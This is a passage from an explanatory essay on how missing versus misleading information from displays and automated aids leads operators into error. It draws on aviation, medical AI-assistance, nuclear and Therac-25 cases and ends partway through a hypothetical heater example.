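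| There is no trouble, but the alarm sounds | She believes there is trouble, so her knowledge is unsound | She has no false belief, but she would be just as unsure if the trouble were real |

A researcher who sees her do nothing about a missed alarm would record an omission error in both cases.

An operator can make a commission error without holding a false belief. She may doubt an alarm and shut the system down anyway, because an unnecessary shutdown does less harm than a fire. If the alarm was false, a researcher can correctly count the shutdown as an error, but that doesn't show the operator believed the alarm.

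An operator can also form a false belief when an alarm is correct. If she has heard dozens of false alarms, she may decide that a true one is false as well, and so fail to recognise the trouble.

Reliance and compliance are tendencies to act, so they don't correspond to unsound and inadequate knowledge. Low compliance with an alarm that is often false can be a reasonable response to inadequate knowledge. High reliance on a silent alarm can come from a false belief or from having too much else to do. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to ask operators what they think the system is doing, preferably before the operators find out that they were wrong.

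### Shown but not taken in

People often don't take in what an interface shows them, although Moses and Shamo assume that an operator takes in all of it. Jones and Endsley (1996), in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, classified the errors described in incident reports to a confidential US aviation reporting system. In about 35 per cent of the errors, the information was available but the person did not monitor or observe it. It was unavailable in about 13 per cent and hard to detect in 11 per cent. People misread it in about 9 per cent and forgot it in 8 per cent. In most of the rest, the person took in the information but did not understand it.

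These proportions probably understate how often information is unavailable, because people can report only the gaps they discover. Even so, a test that assumes perfect perception would not cover the largest group of errors. The categories also don't show how many of these people held false beliefs. A pilot who hasn't looked at the altimeter may know that she is unsure of her altitude, or may assume it hasn't changed.

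In 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight. The pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude much more than the indications of what the automation was doing. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves, or to notice when the automation changed mode.

Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe a part of that flight in which the aircraft was supposed to start descending, but the researchers had put the autopilot in a mode that would hold it at cruising altitude. The display correctly named this mode. Four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before the descent. Of the other 16, nine looked at the name of the wrong mode and did nothing, which leaves seven who did not look at it.

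The nine pilots who looked are harder to explain. Some may have looked at the letters without registering them. Mumaw and Billman note that people's minds can wander while their eyes stay on an instrument, and that people may overlook something unexpected in plain view. In a well-known experiment, almost half of the viewers following the action in a video did not notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through it. Other pilots may have read the letters correctly without knowing what the mode would do. The researchers also asked the pilots how each mode worked, and found gaps in their understanding.

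Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised, which suggests that they had falsely believed the aircraft would descend. Pilots who were merely unsure of the mode would have had less reason to be surprised.

One way to defend the formal account is to include perception in the operator's local state. If a pilot hasn't registered the name of the mode, her local state doesn't contain it, even if the screen shows it. She then can't tell the right mode from the wrong one so, as with the single "wheels up" lamp, no rule can make her knowledge both sound and adequate. A pilot who registers the name but doesn't understand it has the information but lacks a rule, which the original account already allows for.

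This reply works, but it makes the account harder to use. An engineer can read a display's contents from a drawing and find states that no pilot could tell apart, however attentive. But the engineer has to observe pilots to learn whether they notice the differences that the display does show, for example when they are tired after six hours.

Researchers still have little data on how people act on false or missing information. In a report for the FAA, *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, Sarter (2024) found significant gaps in what is known about how pilots should monitor their displays and how they actually do it. Eye-tracking can help, but Mumaw and Billman recommend combining it with other measures, such as what pilots do, what they say, and how they answer questions about the aircraft's state. They consider a correct response the best evidence that a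 pilot has noticed and understood a change.

### Aids that use AI

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, apply the same two types of error to people who use AI. One of their cases is a driver who died in 2016 while watching a film, when his Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. They treat driver assistance as an example of omission, but that label describes only part of what happened. The driver relied on the absence of a warning about the trailer, but he had also failed to comply with several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

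The policy brief collects cases and earlier research but reports no new experiment. Better evidence comes from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were correct about 20 per cent of the time and the very experienced ones about 45 per cent. The radiologists made commission errors, as the students in the flight simulator did, and experience only partly protected them.

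Experience may not protect against omission errors. One study by Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more prone to them. This may be because experience teaches people to recognise a bad suggestion, but years with a reliable system also teach them that they can usually trust it when it gives no warning.

The older finding that training reduces commission errors without eliminating them also seems to hold. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for those whose advice was correct. The trial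 had no untrained group, so it shows that the training did not eliminate the errors but can't show how much it helped.

Omission errors are harder to study with chatbots. A chatbot answers whenever someone asks, so users often have no chance to take a lack of output as a sign that nothing is wrong. Its answer can still leave something out, such as the right diagnosis in a list of possible ones. A doctor who assumes the list is complete then has a false belief, though every item on it may be reasonable.

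Neither medical experiment included people who worked without advice, so some of the drop in accuracy may have come from believing false advice and some from lacking correct advice on a hard case. Skitka's flight experiment could separate these effects for unannounced events, because half of the students had no aid. Including doctors who worked without advice would show how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

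## Which failure is more dangerous, and how is each given a number?

Any sensor can fail, so no real indicator gives sound knowledge under Moses and Shamo's strict definition. That definition also leaves out how often a fault occurs and how much harm it does. An engineer choosing between two imperfect designs needs to estimate both.

### A lamp that is nearly always right

Suppose a car's brake fluid is low on one drive in 1,000, and its warning lamp is unable to light on one drive in 100 (both figures are invented). If the two faults are independent, they coincide on one drive in 100,000. The lamp is dark on almost every drive, so when the driver sees it dark, the chance that the fluid is low is also about one in 100,000.

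By the strict definition, neither this driver nor the driver of a car with no lamp knows that she has enough fluid. But the driver with no lamp has a one in 1,000 chance of low fluid, a hundred times higher than the first driver's.

When the fluid really is low, the lamp stays dark one time in 100, which is much less impressive than the earlier figure. Both figures are correct, but the earlier one is the chance that a dark lamp is misleading, and this one is the chance that the lamp misses low fluid. An engineer who quotes only the earlier figure can make almost any lamp look good, because low fluid is rare. Even a disconnected lamp would correctly stay dark on 999 drives in 1,000.

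*Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) replaces the strict notion of knowledge with a degree of belief. An agent's degree of belief in a fact is the probability of that fact among all the runs in which the agent has its present local state. The agent knows the fact in the possible-worlds sense only if this probability is 1. For the driver with the dark lamp, the degree of belief that she has enough fluid is about 0.99999.

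This number measures what her information supports, which may differ from how sure she feels. For example, suppose her car is old and its lamp is much more likely to have failed. If she still relies on the figure for a new car, she is too sure.

Unsound and inadequate knowledge have natural counterparts here, though Zamir and Moses write about computers and mention neither. An operator's knowledge is unsound to the extent that she is surer than her information warrants. It is inadequate if her information, when correctly weighed, leaves too much doubt for what she has to do.

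### How sure an agent has to be

Moses's earlier principle was that an agent must know any fact that is a necessary condition for its action. Zamir and Moses ask what happens when the condition only has to hold most of the time.

In one example, Alice and Bob should fire together, but each message between them has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost. Alice sends Bob two messages and then fires whatever happens. Bob fires if he receives at least one message, which happens 99 per cent of the time. He also sends back "yes" or "no" to say whether he will fire. When Alice fires, Bob must fire too at least 95 per cent of the time.

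| What Alice receives | Probability | Her degree of belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

The plan easily meets the requirement, although Alice sometimes fires when she is certain that Bob won't. Her average degree of belief is 0.891 + 0.099 + 0, or 0.99, which equals the plan's probability of success. The paper's main theorem is that these two numbers are equal if the agent performs the action at most once in a run and, given the agent's local state, the condition doesn't depend on whether it acts. A pilot's landing qualifies because the gear is already either locked or not when she decides to land.

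Zamir and Moses prove that an agent in a 95 per cent reliable system can be less than 95 per cent sure almost all the time. In one version of their construction, the agent's degree of belief is about 0.949 on 99 per cent of runs and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.95.

A slightly weaker guarantee does hold. If the condition holds with probability at least 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then the agent's degree of belief in it when acting is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε. For example, if the gear must be locked on all but one landing in a million, then on at least 999 landings in 1,000 the pilot's information must support a belief of at least 0.999 that it is locked. However skilled she is, a pilot whose information never supports a belief above 0.99 can meet this requirement only by not landing.

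Refusing to act is often the better choice. If Alice refused to fire whenever she received a "no", the probability that Bob fires when she does would rise from 0.99 to about 0.999. She can do this because she can tell from the message that something is wrong. The driver whose lamp has failed can't do the same, because she can't tell her bad drives from her good ones.

The theorem counts every failure equally, however much harm it does. Aviation regulators begin with the harm.

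### How the FAA rates loss and misleading display

The FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays* (2014), guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft, classifies false data by whether the system or crew is likely to detect the error. If the system flags the error or the crew can easily spot it, the crew know not to use the data. A display is misleading if the error is hard or impossible to detect and the crew are assumed to take the data as correct. By definition, a misleading display gives the crew unsound knowledge. Losing a display usually leaves a gap that the crew know about.

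The ratings come from aircraft that the FAA has already certified. Each has a limit on how often the failure may happen, which the agency now sets out in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Rating | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, or significant extra work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
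| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The guidance on displays gives these examples, among others:

| Information | Loss | Misleading display |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, on all primary displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Altitude, on all primary displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Airspeed, on all primary displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic, if the stall or overspeed warning is also lost |
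| Navigation, for both pilots | Major | Major to hazardous |
| Required indications for one engine | Major | Major |
| Required indications for more than one engine | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Vertical speed, for both pilots | Major | Major |
| Alerts to the crew | Major | Major, though some cases could be worse |

No row rates loss as worse than false information. For attitude, a manufacturer may accept the loss of both primary displays 100 to 10,000 times as often as false attitude on both, depending on whether the loss counts as hazardous or major on that aircraft. Crews can turn to the standby instrument when the primary displays go blank, but they have no obvious reason to look at it when both displays show the same false attitude. They may then steer the aircraft into a dive, as the captain of Copa flight 201 did.

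The engine ratings follow from what a crew would do during takeoff. If the displays show more thrust than the engines are producing, the crew may continue a takeoff that cannot succeed, and either run off the end of the runway or hit an obstacle beyond it. The FAA rates this failure catastrophic, and says it has debated that rating many times and always kept it. If the indications disappear instead, the crew will probably abandon the takeoff at high speed, which is dangerous but usually less so.

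These ratings are examples, not binding rules. The FAA expects every manufacturer to assess its own design, since an aircraft with fewer backups may need more severe ratings. A draft update to the FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays* describes its changes as editorial and doesn't replace the pages with the ratings.

### When losing a display is just as bad

Some of the FAA's other ratings seem to contradict this pattern. The FAA rates losing every attitude display, including the standby, as catastrophic, and it gives the same rating to losing every display of airspeed or altitude. The crew would know that they had no attitude information, but in cloud they would have no other way to tell which way up the aircraft was.

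Losing heading is also rated no worse than having false heading when the crew have the same backup. If they keep an independent compass, the FAA rates loss of the main, gyroscopically stabilised heading as major, and false heading on both pilots' primary displays as major to hazardous. It rates the loss of all heading displays as catastrophic, but in that case the crew have also lost the standby compass, which they could use to discover the error if the primary displays were false. The FAA also allows less strict limits if the crew have correct information about the aircraft's track over the ground, which can partly replace heading.

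The FAA rates false attitude on one pilot's display as hazardous. It raises the rating to catastrophic if the standby instrument has failed too, even though the other pilot's display is still correct, because the crew may not be able to identify the correct display. Suppose one display shows a left bank and the other shows level flight. The pilots can see that one of them must be wrong, so they need not believe anything false, but they can't tell which one to follow. The FAA sets the same limit for this combination of failures as for having no attitude display at all.

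The engine ratings assume a different kind of backup, automatic controls that keep each engine within safe limits whatever the crew do. If the crew must instead protect the engines by watching the indications, losing the indications on more than one engine may be rated catastrophic, the same as false indications.

The equal ratings for crew alerts are harder to interpret. A blank alert screen is easy to notice, but a silent failure like the one in Ohio belongs with misleading displays, because operators can take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

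### One in a billion

A limit of one failure in a billion flight hours is impossible to test directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Manufacturers have to calculate a system's failure rate from those of its parts, and the result depends heavily on whether the parts fail independently.

Suppose each of two attitude displays gives false data once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent and had to occur in the same hour, both displays would be false about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit of once in a billion. But if just one failure in 1,000 has a cause that affects both displays in the same way, both will be false once in 100 million hours, ten times too often. The ice that blocked flight 447's Pitot probes was a common cause of this kind.

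The FAA says in its system safety guidance that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable, and that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, whatever its calculated probability. It may also accept a calculated rate of up to three times the limit. The figures are therefore useful for ranking failures and setting targets, but they do not measure how often aircraft mislead their crews.

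### Integrity and continuity

In satellite navigation, the two failures are called failures of integrity and failures of continuity. Integrity is the degree to which a user can trust the position, and includes a timely warning when the position isn't safe to use. A dangerously wrong position without a warning is therefore a failure of integrity. Continuity is the ability to complete an operation, such as an approach to a runway, without an unplanned interruption. It fails if the receiver gives a warning or stops providing a position halfway through the approach.

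A receiver can't measure its true error, so it calculates a protection level, a distance the error should almost never exceed. It compares this with the alert limit, which is the largest error that is safe for the operation. If the protection level is above the limit, the receiver warns the crew. A more cautious calculation gives a larger protection level and catches more bad positions, but it also interrupts more approaches when the position is good enough.

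International standards set the balance between the two failures by limiting the probability of each. For a Category I precision approach, in which the crew can descend on instruments to about 200 feet, the chance of a dangerously wrong position without a warning within six seconds must be no more than two in 10 million per approach. The chance of losing the service must be no more than eight in a million in any 15 seconds. An approach lasting two and a half minutes has ten such periods, so the standards allow the service to be lost about 400 times as often as it misleads the crew. This ratio is within the range of 100 to 10,000 for attitude displays.

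An interrupted approach is tolerable because the crew can climb away and try again. The limits cover faults in the navigation system but not spoofing, which can mislead crews far more often than one would expect from the integrity figure.

### Pricing the operator's mistake

The FAA considers the crew's likely response when it judges how severe a failure is. In the nuclear industry, analysts estimate the operators' response separately, using human reliability analysis to estimate the probability that operators will fail to do something the plant's safety depends on, such as starting a pump in time. They combine this probability with those of equipment failures to estimate the risk of an accident.

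One widely used method, the cause-based decision trees developed by the US Electric Power Research Institute, has separate trees for "data not available" and "information misleading". An analyst answers a series of yes-or-no questions and reads the probability at the end of the branch. However, the trees' names don't match the distinction between inadequate and unsound knowledge. The questions in the first tree cover both whether the control room has the indication and whether it is accurate, so a false gauge belongs there. The questions in the second cover whether the plant's cues match those described in the procedure, and whether operators were warned about or trained on the difference, so in the terms used here that tree is mostly about a bad rule.

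The US nuclear regulator (NRC)'s newer method, the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, puts both failures under one heading. It divides an operator's work into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating with other teams, and lists 20 factors that can affect this work. Three of them set a base probability of error: how familiar the scenario is, how complex the task is, and how available and reliable the information is. Most of the others, such as training, noise and fatigue, adjust that probability by a weight.

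The NRC treats poor information as one of the main causes of error, which fits the accidents described earlier. But its method combines the availability and reliability of information into a single factor, which makes it easy to overlook how differently the two can affect an operator. The method partly makes up for this by calculating two probabilities, one for errors of thinking or acting and one for running out of time.

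Missing information can greatly increase the second probability. Suppose operators have 30 minutes to act and need 20 on average, with a standard deviation of five. If the times follow a normal distribution, operators will be too late about 2 per cent of the time. If they have to spend another five minutes looking for a missing reading, that rises to about 16 per cent. A false reading may instead keep them from ever starting the task, which increases the first probability.

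A structured panel of experts supplied the numbers for an earlier version of the method, which covered plants running at power. For the current version, the NRC collected data from a large review of studies and operating experience inside and outside the nuclear industry. This is an improvement, but an analyst still has to assume that, for example, an experiment in another industry is a good guide to how a reactor crew will perform. The NRC has also paid a national laboratory, PNNL, to evaluate the technical basis for how the method combines the effects of different factors, which matters because a crew with a false gauge may also be tired and short of time.

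Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021), in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, add such estimates to formal proofs. Their criticism of existing proofs resembles the problem with the strict definition of soundness. A program can search every way a person and a machine might interact and find the errors that lead to trouble, but an engineer can't tell from the results which errors are likely and which are extremely unlikely. They take the probabilities of human errors from CREAM, an established reliability method, and demonstrate the combination on a cash machine.

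CREAM distinguishes failing to observe something from identifying it wrongly or making a faulty diagnosis, which is closer to the distinction between missing and false beliefs. These are still operator errors, though, and an attentive operator can read an inaccurate gauge correctly and still form a false belief. Bolton and colleagues report that earlier researchers found wide error ranges in CREAM and inconsistent predictions between its versions, and they use a revised version meant to fix these problems.

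### What a crew-centred count can miss

An analysis that looks only for crew errors can leave false information almost entirely out of its results. Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, applied a human reliability method called Phoenix to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, one of the two 737 MAX accidents. Of the 13 crew failures they found, nine were in taking action, three were in making decisions, and only one was in gathering information.

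This seems odd for an accident that began with a false angle-of-attack reading. The explanation is that the method counts what the crew did wrong, and the false reading was not their mistake. The one failure in gathering information was that the crew did not respond to the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The same bad sensor had set it off, so the warning was false. (The response the researchers had in mind was to switch off the automatic thrust, as the procedure required whether or not the aircraft was really stalling.)

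The probabilities have the same limitation. For example, the researchers estimate the chance of an incorrect action while holding the control column at 0.00029 in ordinary conditions and 0.0008 with high stress and reduced attention. These figures might help decide how to train pilots, but they don't measure how much safer the flight would have been with a correct sensor. That would require comparing the same crew with and without the false reading.

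### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan comes close to such a comparison, because the same operators lost a reading and later received a false one. On the afternoon of 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off nearly all power to Unit 1, including the batteries for its instruments. The control room lost its lights and gauges, so the operators could no longer see how much water covered the reactor's fuel.

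The plant's owner, TEPCO, treated the gap as a danger in itself. Within about an hour, it declared an emergency because it could not confirm the water level or whether water was reaching the reactor. TEPCO withdrew the declaration for Unit 1 when a reading briefly came back, then restored it when the reading disappeared again.

At about 9:20 p.m., workers powered a level gauge with temporary batteries. It showed water about 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel, and later readings that evening were higher. TEPCO's later calculations suggest that the water had fallen below the top of the fuel by early evening and the fuel was already badly damaged. The gauge worked by comparing the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a separate column of water, which was supposed to stay full. Heat had probably boiled away some of the water in the column, and a shorter column makes the reactor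 level look higher. When workers recalibrated the gauge in May, they found the water more than five metres below the top of the fuel.

The false reading was reassuring for a while, but other evidence began to contradict it. Radiation rose in the buildings that evening. Shortly before midnight, workers managed to read the pressure in the steel vessel around the reactor, and it was far higher than it should have been if cooling had been working. The plant's managers then began preparing to release the pressure.

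The blank gauges led TEPCO to declare an emergency, while the false gauge made the situation look better than it was. Both effects fit the FAA's ratings. But the false reading cannot have caused the initial fuel damage, which had probably happened before the gauge came back. The missing information probably did more harm, because the operators could not monitor the reactor during the hours when cooling could have helped most.

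Even in those hours, missing information led to a false belief. Unit 1's isolation condenser, an emergency cooling system, could work without pumps. Its valves had closed when their control power failed, and the operators could not see the valves' positions. Managers in the emergency centre thought for much of the evening that the system was still cooling the reactor, although no gauge was giving them a false reading.

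One accident cannot show which failure is generally worse. The two failures occurred at different stages, when the operators had different options left, and nobody can know what would have happened if the gauge had stayed blank. The accident does show that missing information can be disastrous even when operators recognise that it is missing and treat it as an emergency.

### Noticing and having somewhere else to look

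An operator can recover from either failure if she notices it and has another source of information she can use in time. Suppose she has such a source 90 per cent of the time. If her display goes blank, she will almost certainly notice, so she fails to recover about 10 per cent of the time. If the display gives a plausible false value and she notices only 20 per cent of the time, she recovers in 18 per cent of cases and fails in 82 per cent. These invented figures assume that noticing the failure and having a source are independent, but they illustrate why the FAA usually treats misleading displays as worse than blank ones.

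If the operator has no other source of information, she fails to recover whether the display is false or blank, however quickly she notices. A flight crew in cloud with no attitude display is in this position, and the operators at Fukushima largely were during the blackout. A blank display can also lose its advantage if the operator doesn't notice it. If an alarm fails silently and she has the same 20 per cent chance of noticing as with a false value, she fails to recover 82 per cent of the time in both cases.

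A misleading display is usually more dangerous than a missing one when the operator has another source of information, because only a missing display reliably prompts her to use that source. The two can be equally dangerous when she has no other source or doesn't notice that anything is missing.

Missing information can be worse than false information, since a false reading may be close to the truth. A speedometer that always reads 2 miles per hour too high gives the driver a false belief every time she looks, but she is better off with it than with no speedometer. The error may make her drive a little more slowly. Under the strict definition, her knowledge is unsound, just as it would be if the needle were stuck at 20.

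## How can a design be tested for both failures?

The definitions of soundness and adequacy lead to a test that an engineer can carry out on paper before anyone builds the system:

1. List the states the system can be in, including those that follow from a fault or an unusual sequence of actions.
2. Mark the unacceptable ones.
3. Write down everything the operator sees and hears in each state.
4. Group the states in which she sees and hears the same things.
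5. Look for a group that mixes acceptable and unacceptable states.
6. For each group, write down what an operator is likely to conclude, and check this against every state in the group.

The first five steps test the display. If a group is mixed, as with the single landing-gear lamp, training cannot make the operator's knowledge both sound and adequate. The sixth step tests her mental model. Her knowledge is unsound if any conclusion she draws is false in at least one state of the group, and inadequate if she would not recognise an unacceptable state.

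Moses and Shamo apply their definitions to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with a beam of electrons or X-rays. It massively overdosed six people in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). In two of the accidents, both at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the operator had corrected the prescription on her screen just before treatment, but the machine had not fully processed the correction.

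### Nine states and seven screens

In the model, the operator's screen shows whether she has entered a prescription, whether she has edited it, and whether the machine is ready or treating. If she edits at most once, Moses and Shamo's rules allow nine states:

| State | Data on the screen | Status on the screen | Prescription the machine has processed | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Not ready | None | Yes |
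| Entered | Original | Not ready | None yet | Yes |
| Ready, no edit | Original | Ready | Original | Yes |
| Treating, no edit | Original | Treating | Original | Yes |
| Edited, waiting | Edited | Not ready | Original only | Yes |
| Ready with the edit | Edited | Ready | Edited | Yes |
| Treating with the edit | Edited | Treating | Edited | Yes |
| Ready without the edit | Edited | Ready | Original only | Yes |
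| Treating without the edit | Edited | Treating | Original only | **No** |

Moses and Shamo count only the last state as unacceptable, but their formula for it omits a condition. It requires only that the machine is treating and has not processed an edited prescription, so a computer check using the formula as written would mark every unedited treatment as unacceptable. Their explanation in words includes the missing condition, that the operator has made an edit.

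The nine states produce only seven different screens. "Treating with the edit" looks the same as "treating without the edit", but only one is acceptable, so the display fails the test.

But a warning at that point would come too late. In the first Tyler accident, the patient probably received the overdose in less than a second. The test must also mark "ready without the edit" as unacceptable, since that state is the operator's last chance to stop. The screen is the same in this state as in "ready with the edit", so the display fails there as well. In the body of their paper, Moses and Shamo point out that the operator believes the machine is ready in both states and is right in only one.

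### Checking the proof

Their Theorem 2 says that no mental model could give the operator adequate knowledge of this machine. The proof compares two runs:

| Screen | Slow edit | Fast edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No data, not ready | No data, not ready |
| 2 | Original data, not ready | Original data, not ready |
| 3 | Original data, ready | Edited data, ready |
| 4 | Edited data, not ready | Edited data, treating |
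| 5 | Edited data, ready | |
| 6 | Edited data, treating | |

In the slow run, the machine processes the original prescription, the operator edits it, and the machine processes the edit. In the fast run, she edits while the machine is still processing the original, and it never processes the edit. Both runs end with the same screen. The treatment in the fast run is unacceptable, but the operator cannot rule out the slow run, so she does not know in the possible-worlds sense that anything is wrong. Moses and Shamo then use Corollary 2 to conclude that she does not boundedly know it either, and so fails the detection condition.

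That last step is unjustified, because Corollary 2 covers only sound systems and Moses and Shamo apply it to all systems. Suppose an operator has learned to conclude "something is wrong" whenever the machine treats a patient after an edit. She meets the detection condition in the fast run, regardless of what she knows in the possible-worlds sense. The theorem still holds, but only because Moses and Shamo's definition of adequacy also requires soundness, and this operator is wrong in the slow run.

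They also claim that no sound setup exists for this design, which is too strong. An operator who infers nothing about the machine from the word "ready" has trivially sound knowledge, like the undecided pilot with the "wheels up" lamp. They have shown only that the operator they describe, who takes the machine to be ready whenever the screen says so, has unsound knowledge, and that no other operator could have knowledge that is both sound and adequate.

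### What the operator might remember

The proof also assumes that the operator does not remember earlier screens, since the operator's local state in this model contains only the present one. Both runs end on the screen "edited data, ready", but only the slow run shows "edited data, not ready" first.

An operator who remembered the earlier screens could therefore follow the rule "after an edit, don't start the treatment unless the screen has first gone back to 'not ready'". This rule is always right in the nine-state model, so she would have the information she needs, and Theorem 2 would no longer follow. In the body of the paper, Moses and Shamo describe two runs in which the operator's local states are the same throughout, but in the runs in their appendix, those states match only at the beginning and the end.

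The paper test can allow for the operator's memory if the engineer tracks which states the machine could be in, given all the screens so far. She starts with the set of possible initial states. After each new screen, she replaces the set with the states that the machine could have reached from it and that would produce that screen. Only "ready without the edit" remains after the third screen of the fast run, and only "ready with the edit" remains after the fifth screen of the slow run. Neither set is mixed, so an operator with a perfect memory passes. This takes more work, since nine states can form 511 different non-empty sets, though few of them occur here.

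We cannot conclude from the model that the operator in Tyler could have known. The clue in the model comes from how it divides time into steps, and the real machine may not have offered a clue that a person could use. Leveson and Turner explain that the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, in several short stages, and that the software checked for edits only during the first stage. A later edit changed the screen, but the part of the program that set the beam did not detect it. The operator then saw "beam ready", as she expected. Someone who knew about the eight seconds might have wondered whether the message had come too soon after the edit. But the manufacturer's engineers spent a day testing the machine after the first Tyler accident and could not reproduce the fault.

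Theorem 2 holds for an operator who relies on the present screen, such as someone who takes over the console after a colleague has made an edit. To extend it to an operator with a good memory, Moses and Shamo would need two runs that show her the same screens in the same order, with no difference in timing that she could notice. The model can't establish whether the real Therac-25 had such runs, because that depends on how its screens behaved.

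### The "data ready" signal

Moses and Shamo propose that an edit should turn the ready indicator red and perhaps stop the machine from doing anything further. The machine would display a "data ready" signal only when it had processed the new data. They refer to a Theorem 4 that proves this is enough, but in the appendix they say only that the result is easy to see.

Rechecking the table confirms this. With the new signal, "ready without the edit" no longer looks like "ready with the edit", so an operator who sees no signal knows not to treat. If the edit also locks the machine until it has processed the new data, "treating without the edit" can't occur, so the operator doesn't need to detect it.

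This holds only if the "data ready" signal depends on the actual settings of the beam. When the operator changed the type of beam, the change appeared on her screen and in a value shared by several parts of the program. One part used that value to turn the equipment in the beam's path to its new position. Another had already used the old value to set the beam, and did not check the value again. A programmer could easily have made the signal compare the screen with the shared value. The two would have matched, and the signal would have come on even though the beam still had its old settings. The valve lamp at Three Mile Island had the same flaw, because it indicated the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position.

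### What the accident record adds

On 21 March 1986, the operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key until she reached the bottom of the screen, which now read "verified" and "beam ready". She pressed "B" to turn on the beam. The machine shut down with the messages "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", and its display showed that it had delivered 6 units of the 202 she had requested. She was used to such interruptions, so she pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine shut down in the same way. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months after the treatment.

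Moses and Shamo's model ends when treatment begins, so it can explain why the operator pressed "B" but not why she pressed "P". When she pressed "P", her screen looked quite different from that of a normal treatment. She could see that something had gone wrong, but not whether the dose had been too high or too low. A sheet on the side of the machine described Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error, and a technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later testified that this could mean either.

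The six-step test would miss this problem because an underdose and an overdose are both outside the specification, so the states that share this message are all unacceptable and the group isn't mixed. Yet the operator may be right to continue after a real underdose, while after an overdose she has to stop and see to the patient. An engineer should therefore mark each state with the right response, not just as acceptable or unacceptable, and look for groups whose states call for different responses.

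In Tyler, the dose display seemed to settle the question, but it was wrong. According to an FDA memo quoted in *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, the program did not warn the operator when radiation exceeded what the machine's dose sensors could measure, which may explain the low figure. Leveson and Turner report a similar error in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, when the display read "no dose" after each of five attempts to treat a patient who had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. A reliable "data ready" signal would not have made either reading more accurate.

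The operators had also learned a bad rule, something like "a low-dose message means a low dose, so press P". The machine used a "pause" for faults classed as less serious, and an operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that low-dose messages were common. That operator had also learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, all attributed to underdoses. The rule must have seemed well supported, but as at the Texas City refinery, past success was poor evidence because the dangerous case had not yet come up, or nobody had recognised it.

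She also lacked information, because the patient was in a shielded room, the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Three weeks later, she corrected the same kind of mistake while treating another patient, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom was working. She heard a loud noise from the machine and the patient moaning, and ran into the room. The hospital's physicist stopped using the machine at once and worked with her to reproduce the fault, but the patient died the following month. An engineer who carries out the third step of the test should include sources of information such as monitors and intercoms, and should also ask what the operator knows when they are not working.

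Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed the software. Leveson and Turner base their explanation of the Tyler fault on AECL's own description, which they say leaves some questions unanswered.

### Running the machine and the manual together

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who studied cockpit automation, developed a test that accounts for memory from the start. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002) describes both the machine and the operator's understanding of it, usually taken from a manual or training course, as sets of states with events that move the machine from one state to another. An analyst then runs the two descriptions side by side and looks for points where they differ.

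A hypothetical heater illustrates the test. It has five states, two of which are unacceptable. It has one button and no display, and it sometimes beeps.

| State of the heater | Acceptable? | If someone presses the button | If it beeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Yes | Heats with the thermostat | Never beeps |
| Heating with the thermostat | Yes | Cools down | Has reached its temperature, and cools down |
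| Cooling down | Yes | Heats without the thermostat | Has cooled, and is off |
| Heating without the thermostat | No | Cools down | Has overheated, and locks |
| Locked | No | Nothing | Never beeps |

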